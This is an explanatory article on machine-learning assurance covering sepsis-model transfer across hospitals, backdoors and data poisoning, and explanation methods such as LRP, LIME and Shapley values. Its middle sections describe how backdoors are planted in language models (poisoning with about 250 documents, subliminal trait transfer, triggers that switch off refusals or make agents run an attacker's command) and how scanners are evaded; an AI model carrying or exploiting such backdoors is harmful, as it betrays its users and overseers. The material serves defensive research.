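PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

In Oregon the sensitivity was 60%, the specificity 88% and the prevalence, after exclusions, 6.4%. The formula gives 0.0384 / (0.0384 + 0.1123), so about 25% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. At a hospital with MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.1178), or about 8%. Staff would have to examine about twelve flagged patients to find one case, instead of four, even though the model ranks patients as well as before.

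Prevalence can differ much more than this. In the studies covered by *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, it ranged from 0.15% to 50%. The Oregon model's alerts would be right 0.7% of the time at the lowest prevalence and 83% of the time at the highest.

MetroHealth's actual figure was 20%, because the specificity there was 96%. Where sepsis is rare, many of the patients without it are less ill and easier to rule out, which offsets some of the loss. A hospital that knows its sepsis prevalence can use the formula for a first estimate, but it can't assume that sensitivity and specificity will stay the same.

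### Measuring how different two hospitals are

Prevalence is a single number, and two hospitals can differ in hundreds of ways. One way to summarise the differences is to train a classifier to guess which hospital a record comes from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the procedure, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues suggested in 2006. Engineers label one hospital's records 0 and the other's 1, train the classifier on some of them and measure its error e on the rest. The proxy A-distance is then

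2(1 − 2e).

The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (e = 0.5) and 2 when it is never wrong (e = 0). An error of 20% gives 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2.

The two samples should be the same size. If 90% of the records came from one hospital, a classifier that always named that hospital would have an error of 10%, and the calculated distance between two identical hospitals would be 1.6. The distance also depends on how strong the classifier is. A weak one may miss an important difference, while a strong one may tell the hospitals apart because one laboratory rounds potassium to one decimal place and the other to two. A large distance is therefore a reason to check which variables the classifier used to identify the hospital, and to ask clinicians whether the sepsis model needs them.

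The proxy A-distance ignores outcomes. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed a distance between labelled data sets that includes them. Optimal transport treats each data set as a pile of earth and looks for the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other. Here, the cost of matching a record (x, y) with a record (x′, y′) is

(distance from x to x′)² + (distance from label y to label y′)².

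The method compares two labels by comparing the groups of records that carry them. Suppose hospital A has one patient without sepsis, with a lactate level of 1, and one septic patient with a level of 3. At hospital B the levels are 1 and 4. The pair without sepsis contributes 0 to the total. The septic pair adds 1 for the lactate and another 1 for the labels, because the two septic groups are also 1 apart. The average over the two pairs is 1, and the distance between the datasets is its square root, also 1.

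According to *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023), this distance correlates strongly with how well a model does after training on one data set and fine-tuning on the other. Matching every record is slow on large data sets. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the comparison by repeatedly projecting each record and its label onto a single number, because sets of single numbers are easy to compare. In its tests, the faster distance also correlated well with transfer performance, both on images and on texts such as news articles and product reviews.

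Those results concern fine-tuned models, so they may mislead a hospital that wants to copy a model unchanged. Suppose hospital B's two patients had the same lactate levels as A's but the opposite diagnoses. The method represents each label only by the records that carry it, so it would match A's septic group with B's healthy one and give a distance of 0. Fine-tuning could easily correct the swapped labels, but a copied model would get both patients wrong.

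### When similar patients have different outcomes

A theoretical result by Ben-David and colleagues sets out what similarity would have to include. As *Discriminative Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) presents it, a model's error in a new setting is at most the sum of its error in the old setting, the distance between the two settings' inputs, and the lowest combined error a single model can achieve across both settings. Engineers can estimate the first two without outcomes from the new hospital. They can't estimate the third that way, and usually assume it is small.

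An invented example shows what can go wrong. A sepsis alarm sounds if anyone has ordered a lactate test for the patient, and uses no other information. Hospitals A and B both test 20% of their patients, and 6.8% of patients in each have sepsis. Doctors at A order the test when they suspect sepsis, so 30% of the tested patients have it, compared with 1% of the rest. Doctors at B order it routinely after serious injuries, so 3% of the tested patients have sepsis, compared with 7.75% of the rest.

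No classifier could tell the two hospitals' inputs apart, so the proxy A-distance is 0. Yet the alarm catches 88% of septic patients at A and only 9% at B. Its error, counting both false alarms and missed cases, is 14.8% at A and 25.6% at B. The best single rule for the two hospitals is never to sound the alarm, which has a combined error of 6.8% + 6.8% = 13.6%. The bound on B's error is therefore 14.8% + 0 + 13.6% = 28.4%. The bound holds but is not much help, because it would be the same for a hospital that used the test exactly as A does.

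*Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) gives a related bound that is more informative here. It replaces the best model's combined error with the average difference between the two settings in how inputs relate to outcomes. The chance of sepsis differs between A and B by 27 percentage points for tested patients and 6.75 for the rest, which averages 10.8 points across all patients. Adding this to 14.8% gives 25.6%, exactly the error at B. But calculating this bound requires outcomes from B.

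Training a network whose internal features look the same for both hospitals does not reliably avoid the problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which a model with such features has a low error in the old setting but fails in the new one. It also proves that if the outcome is more common in one setting, making the features match forces some error. In the extreme case, where the features are distributed identically at Oregon and MetroHealth, any model that uses them must flag the same share of patients at both. Sepsis rates there are 7.1% and 2.2%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 4.9%.

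### What local validation costs

Without local outcomes, similarity measures can't show whether a sepsis model will work at a new hospital, so hospitals have to test models on their own patients. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and Epic told TechTarget that it gives customers the same advice. But many health systems install such tools without checking them.

The amount of data a hospital needs to test the model depends mostly on how rare sepsis is. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points either way, a hospital needs roughly 370 septic patients. That means about 5,800 encounters at Oregon's prevalence, 20,600 at MetroHealth's and 110,000 in the children's emergency departments. Mass General Brigham's two smallest, most remote hospitals recorded 102 cases in total in five and a half months, so together they would need about 20 months to reach that number. Past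 records can shorten the wait, and a computer can apply a definition such as Sepsis-3 to them, though someone should check a sample of the results by hand.

Retraining requires far more data. Mass General Brigham trained one model for all its hospitals on about 250,000 encounters, which its two smallest hospitals would take ten years to collect. The area under the curve was 0.89 at those two hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.88 at the academic centres. Sharing a model within a region seems a sensible compromise for small hospitals, although each still needs to measure its own prevalence and set its own threshold.

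A hospital that retrains a model on its own records still avoids much of the work of building one. Epic supplied Mass General Brigham with the type of model, the list of inputs and the hyperparameters, and the hospitals' staff mapped the inputs to local records and ran the training. They then had the model score patients for more than five months without showing clinicians any alerts, so that they could measure its accuracy first.

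The vendor's evidence loses most of its value, because each organisation that has adopted the second model may be running a different version of it, and testing one version doesn't test the others. Such tests are still evidence about Epic's training procedure. It produced areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92 under Sepsis-3 in all five health systems described here, so another hospital can reasonably expect a useful ranking of its patients. But the hospital can't infer from these tests which score should trigger an alert, or how many of its alerts will be false.

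## A backdoor that survives retraining: checking models made by others

A hospital that copies a sepsis model also copies its faults, as does a carmaker that builds on a downloaded image network. Ashmore and colleagues list the problem of ensuring that existing models are free from faults as ML08. Many faults are accidents, but the hardest to find are probably those that someone hid on purpose. A backdoor is a planted fault that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the input, so tests that don't contain the trigger can't reveal it.

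### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained networks to recognise US stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and planted backdoors in some of them. One trigger was a yellow square at the bottom of the sign, about the size of a Post-it note. A network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of ordinary images correctly and the backdoored one 89.3%, but the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

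In another version, the trigger made the network give any sign a random wrong label. The researchers then simulated an unsuspecting user who adapts a US network to Swedish signs by keeping the early layers and retraining the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| US, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| US, backdoored (random wrong label) | 86.4% | 1.3% |
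| Swedish, built on the honest one | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, built on the backdoored one | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Swedish, built on a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger reduced the accuracy of the Swedish network without the backdoor by 2.5 percentage points, and that of the network that inherited it by 13.3. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 25%, but that figure is for the version with a strengthened backdoor, which was also less accurate on ordinary images.

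The fault survived retraining because it was in the layers that the user keeps. In the last of these layers in the US network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. Clean Swedish images hardly activate them, so retraining leaves the new connections from these neurons close to their random starting values. This would explain why the trigger made the Swedish network less accurate in general instead of producing one chosen error.

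A user who compared the two ordinary Swedish networks on clean test images would have picked the backdoored one, because it scored 2.2 points higher. A code review would also have missed the backdoor, which is in the parameters and leaves the network's structure unchanged. Scores for each type of sign might have hinted at the problem. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the US network's average accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 points, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. However, a buyer has no copy without the backdoor for comparison, and would probably conclude that speed-limit signs are hard to recognize.

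Trying possible triggers is also infeasible without some way to narrow the search. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30,000 years.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

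One of their two main results concerns an inspector who can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside the model. The method can add a backdoor to any classifier, and it relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. An inspector without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

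In the other, stronger result, the inspector has all the model's parameters and the training data, and still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple training methods, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Both methods start from random numbers. The dishonest company follows the method exactly, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with those numbers. To detect the tampering, the inspector would have to solve problems that cryptographers and computer scientists believe are intractable.

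The theorem for all classifiers does not cover inspectors who can read the parameters, and the theorem for such inspectors does not extend to deep networks like the sign classifiers or to language models. Neither covers backdoors planted by adding bad examples to the training data, which the authors expect to leave traces. The paper's remark that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than its proofs. A scanner may well find most of the backdoors people actually plant. But no amount of querying can certify that a classifier from an untrusted source is clean, and an assurance case shouldn't claim that it can.

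Undetectable backdoors can also make robustness hard to prove. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method. The resulting classifier would pass every efficient test for robustness even though every input had an adversarial example close by. A verifier that never made mistakes would have to run very slowly on some of these networks or give no answer.

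### How few documents it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model, because language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of such poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 poisoned documents of average length for this kind of attack.

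In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or twice as much text per parameter. Each configuration was trained with three random seeds.

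They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. For the model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

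Gibberish is easy to plant and fairly harmless, and the study did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) later tested this kind of survival in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The backdoors survived three stages of clean further training and still made the finished agent issue the attacker's command, while the models' benchmark scores didn't change. But this took poisoning 0.1% of the training data, roughly 600 times the share used for the 13-billion-parameter model in the earlier study, and one of the two kinds of poison worked much less well. Together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents are enough to corrupt a finished agent.

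In some cases, retraining may remove more of the poison's effect from a larger model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted online discussions to make models prefer one named entity to another, without a trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, so a result at one size and stage may not hold at another.

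### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A reviewer who reads poisoned documents may at least notice something odd in them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a way for a trait to pass between models through data that look entirely innocent, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

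1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. In the original experiments, this removed 23% to 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).
3. Fine-tune a "student" model, usually a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
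4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings and 100 times each.

The student model often outputs "cat". Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced it in the Qwen model.

Nief and colleagues found that it depends heavily on how the student is trained. Like the original study, they trained open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and learns a small addition to them. A matrix of parameters W₀ becomes

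W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, the rank r is their width, and α scales the addition. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, an addition of rank 8 has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. When the researchers trained all the parameters, it disappeared.

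The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Before training, the Qwen model chose "wolf" 8.9% of the time. A student trained and tested with a prompt that named it ChatGPT did so up to 97.9% of the time, but only 0.9% of the time when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA settings and context.

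Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA may be too dismissive, since many developers use LoRA to save computation. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree that the effect is typically absent when all parameters are trained freely. But they also produced it with explicit penalties that limit how far training changes the model, and more data made it stronger. The constraint on training seems to matter more than LoRA itself.

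Other tests suggest that this transfer is real but unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method worked clearly in one of four models and failed for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers, and two of five animal preferences passed strongly between copies of GPT-4.1 nano. Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the questions were broad enough. A developer who trains on another model's output therefore can't rely on reading that output to find out what else the student will learn.

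### Searching for the trigger

Most post-hoc checks try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse as the first such method. For each class of an image classifier, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the patch is probably a trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on images of every class, so it may not detect a backdoor that affects only images of stop signs.

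Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that it can find a highly successful "trigger" for classes that nobody has poisoned. One of these looked like an aeroplane, so the network classified it as "airplane". The search also sometimes gets stuck and misses a real backdoor.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on such faults, in which teams competed to scan models they had not seen before. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, judge trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach. Statistical checks on the parameters were faster but much less effective on large models. The programme also found "natural" trojans, accidental faults caused by spurious correlations like the one between cows and grass. A scanner that reports one has raised a false alarm about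 sabotage but still found a fault, and ML08 covers faults of any origin.

For language models, the winning scanner, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence will give each later word of that sentence a high probability once the first word appears, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether such a sentence follows. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, its area under the ROC curve was 0.98, against an average of 0.61 for five older methods.

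The same report calls large language models an unsolved security problem. The two statements are compatible, because the backdoors in the BAIT tests all produced a fixed sentence. An attacker could use an abstract idea as the trigger, or make the model respond with a general tendency instead of a fixed sentence.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the response. It relies on three patterns in backdoored models. They tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them, including the trigger. The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. It collects text the model has memorised, picks out recurring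 phrases and ranks them by how well they fit these patterns.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. If backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, as with sepsis alarms. For example, if one model in 1,000 in a public collection has a backdoor and the scanner flags 1% of clean models, only about 8% of its alarms will be right.

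Its weaknesses follow from its assumptions. Microsoft says that it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, may miss some kinds of trigger, and needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a vendor offers only online. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether models leak their poisoning data, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a released trigger-reconstruction scanner flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole task and had no trigger phrase, and their median score was slightly lower than that of clean models.

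For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. The simplest method did best. It adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the bad behaviour follows. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list, so this shows only that the method can recognise a trigger it is given. Three methods that search for a trigger step by step never found it, and instead produced strings that break down a model's refusals in general, whether or not it has a backdoor.

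Such strings also made the ranking unreliable. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to manipulate deserves suspicion anyway.

A scanner also works only until attackers adapt to it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the parameters, without running the model, for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Against an attacker who knew the method, it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. An assurance case should therefore treat detection rates as a best case if the backdoors tested were not designed to evade the scanner.

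### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who suspects a backdoor could try to remove it without finding the trigger. Pruning deletes parts of a network, in the hope that the backdoor occupies a few parts that aren't needed for ordinary inputs. The sign networks seem good candidates because they have neurons dedicated to the backdoor. Gu and colleagues suggested inspecting any part of a network that stays inactive during validation.

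In language models, the effect of pruning depends on the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues pruned half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. For backdoors that switch off refusals, the success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make answers negative in tone, similar pruning lowered the success rate from 46% to 26% and the knowledge score from 0.58 to about 0.44, so it damaged the knowledge almost as much as the backdoor. With 90% of the heads pruned, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the measured success rate of the backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%. Some of that rise may be a measurement error, if the language model that judged the answers mistook broken text for negative text.

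Further training is the other common remedy. In the study by Souly and colleagues, clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and the speed depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. They also analysed adding random noise to each input, which can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows the noise can prepare for it.

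Backdoors are easier to remove once someone has reconstructed the trigger, because developers can then train the model to ignore it. One TrojAI team used this method to lower the success rate of backdoors in text classifiers from 98.7% to 5.8%. An attacker who can try repeatedly would still succeed about once in 17 attempts. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

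### What a record of origin adds

Inspecting the buyer's model file can't establish who made it, what they made it from, or whether it is the same file that somebody else tested. Provenance records can establish these things if people keep them properly.

The easiest thing to check is the file's identity. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-made networks, and found 22 model pages with no hash. One well-known model had a hash that didn't match the download, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned this. The model's author had probably forgotten to update the hash, but a swapped file would have caused the same mismatch.

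A matching hash shows only that the file is the one described on the page, and an attacker who controls the page can post the hash of a backdoored model. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended digital signatures, which tie a file to its publisher. A hospital can use a signature to confirm that its sepsis model is the exact version in a published validation study, since even an excellent study may be about a different model.

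A reviewer can learn more from records of training. If a model was trained on another model's output, the reviewer needs to know which model that was and whether the two models share an origin, since the output may look harmless. For the backdoors hidden in random numbers, the buyer could supply the numbers and ask for a proof that the company used them and followed the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs, which exist but require the company to do considerably more computation than the training alone. They suit a buyer who rents computing power, but don't yet work for one who also relies on the company to decide how to train.

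A record can also be false, and even an accurate one doesn't guarantee clean data. A complete list of the web pages used to train a language model could include 250 poisoned pages that nobody has noticed. If someone later discovers them, developers can use the list to find which models were trained on those pages. Records are also useful when one network is built from another. The owner of the Swedish sign classifier could test it for years without learning that it was built from an American one, and would need a record of that to know that a warning about the American network applied to theirs too.

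## The horse classifier that read a caption: from single explanations to general claims

Backdoor triggers are hard to find because nobody knows what to look for, and a classifier can also acquire one by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a line of text. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its data set, PASCAL VOC 2007, had a source tag near the bottom edge, added by a website about horses. Researchers had used the data set, which has 9,963 photographs, as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

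The problem was not visible in the test scores either. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and adds up weighted evidence from them. Its average precision on horses (the share of correct detections, averaged over all levels of recall) was 80.45%, close to the 81.60% scored by a deep neural network that relied mainly on the horse and rider.

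Explanations of single photographs exposed the difference. To use such explanations in an assurance case, engineers must generalize from a few photographs to every photograph the model may receive. The survey lists this problem as ML10. Ashmore and colleagues found several methods for explaining single outputs but no systematic way to infer a model's general properties from those explanations.

### Dividing a score among the pixels

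Lapuschkin and colleagues explained each output with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the model's score for "horse" and passes that score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If unit j has relevance R_j, and z_ij is what unit i in the layer below contributed to it, then unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and two units below contributed 2 and 1 to it. They receive relevances of 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score. Colouring the pixels by relevance produces a heatmap.

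On photographs with a tag, the Fisher vector model's heatmaps were brightest at the tag. The model no longer detected a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they directly test whether the tag changes the output.

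### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Nobody wants to read thousands of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar ones:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, here 20 × 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most like it.
4. Estimate how many separate groups the links form.
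5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

The fourth step uses the matrix L = D − W, where W has a 1 for each linked pair and D lists how many links each heatmap has. L has one zero eigenvalue for each unconnected group. For example, four heatmaps linked in two pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so analysts look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

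For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. In one, the model relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the remaining two it relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. A difference in shape was enough to split one strategy into two groups, so a group is not quite the same as a strategy. Clustering the photographs themselves showed only one group, which would not have revealed the model's reliance on the tag.

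SpRAy also found a fault in the better model. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the empty borders by copying pixels from the edge. The network used these borders, which were mostly plain blue sky, to classify some aeroplane photographs. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

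The method is only partly automatic. According to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger data sets, the original researchers judged the number of groups by eye. A strategy that the model uses on only a few photographs may also never form a group.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only a model's outputs, whereas LRP needs access to its internal calculations. Given a photograph, LIME divides it into patches, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's scores from which patches are still visible.

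If f is the classifier, x the original photograph and g a candidate formula, LIME chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches it still has. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes copies close to the original count more. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 37%, and a copy at 2σ has 2%. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the formula short enough to read. In the paper, g is a weighted sum of at most K patches, or K words if the input is text.

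In an invented example, a horse photograph has two patches, the animal and the tag, and the model's score depends on them as follows.

| Visible | Horse score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Animal only | 30 |
| Tag only | 60 |
| Both | 90 |

If LIME gives nearly all the weight to the original and the two copies that each lack one patch, the tag gets 90 − 30 = 60 and the animal gets 90 − 60 = 30. A wider σ would make the empty picture count too and lower both numbers, and no width is obviously right.

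Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that the important words were known, and it recovered over 90% of them. They also name two limits. No set of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. And if a model is highly irregular even close to x, a weighted sum may not describe it.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the features are the players and the model's score is the winnings. You add the features one at a time and note how much each changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order.

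In the horse example, the animal and the tag can be added in two orders. If the animal comes first, it adds 30 − 10 = 20 and the tag then adds 90 − 30 = 60. If the tag comes first, it adds 60 − 10 = 50 and the animal then adds 90 − 60 = 30. The animal's value is (20 + 30)/2 = 25, and the tag's is (60 + 50)/2 = 55. They add up to 80, the difference between the full score and the empty one. This property, called completeness, does not hold for LIME's values of 60 and 30.

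For M features, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S runs over all sets of the other features and v(S) is the score with only the features in S. Twenty features already have more than a million combinations, so software estimates the sum from a sample. The most widely used program, SHAP, does so by solving the same kind of fitting problem as LIME, with weights taken from game theory. It also has to decide what "absent" means for something like a patient's age, and fills the gap with values from other records.

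### Picking, averaging and merging

One way to learn about the whole model is to explain many cases and read a well-chosen few. SP-LIME, from the same paper as LIME, scores each feature j by its importance, I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|), where W_ij is the feature's weight in explanation i. It then picks cases one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that SP-LIME can require a lot of computation because it must explain every case before choosing any.

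SP-LIME leaves rare strategies until last. Suppose 64 explanations rest on one word, 25 on another and one on a third, all with a weight of 1. SP-LIME gives the words importances of 8, 5 and 1, so a reader with time for two cases never sees the third word. The selection also doesn't show that the first word matters far more often than the second. Photographs are harder to handle because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in the next, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues left for future work.

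Averaging is simpler. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes how Shapley values computed across a whole data set can be combined to describe the model as a whole. But an average can hide what an auditor is looking for. In the invented example, the tag is worth 55 where it appears. If it appears in a fifth of the photographs and is worth nothing in the rest, its average is 11. The animal's average is 21, so the animal seems to matter more, although the tag dominates in every photograph that has one. Positive and negative values can also cancel out, so a feature that adds 10 in half the cases and subtracts 10 in the others averages zero.

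An average heatmap depends on where features appear in the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network recognised some ships by their sails and others by the bow or wheelhouse, but the average heatmap showed only that ships tend to be in the middle of the picture. The average for horses did highlight the corner with the tag, because the tag was nearly always in the same place.

A third approach merges local explanations written as rules. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly combines the two most similar sets of rules. Suppose one rule is to refuse loans to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another is to refuse loans above 5,000 to anyone aged 40 or over. The merged rule keeps only the condition they share, age, and uses the lower threshold, so everyone aged 40 or over is refused. That includes a 42-year-old manager who wants to borrow 1,000, whom neither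 original rule covered. Where two rules disagree, GLocalX instead narrows the less accurate one so that they overlap less. It keeps a merger only if the gain in simplicity justifies the loss in fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model agree.

For a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, with a fidelity of 0.86. The six rules are easy to read, but their predictions differ from the model's for roughly 90 of the 649 defendants in the test set. Some defendants may fall under no rule, and GLocalX gives them the most common answer.

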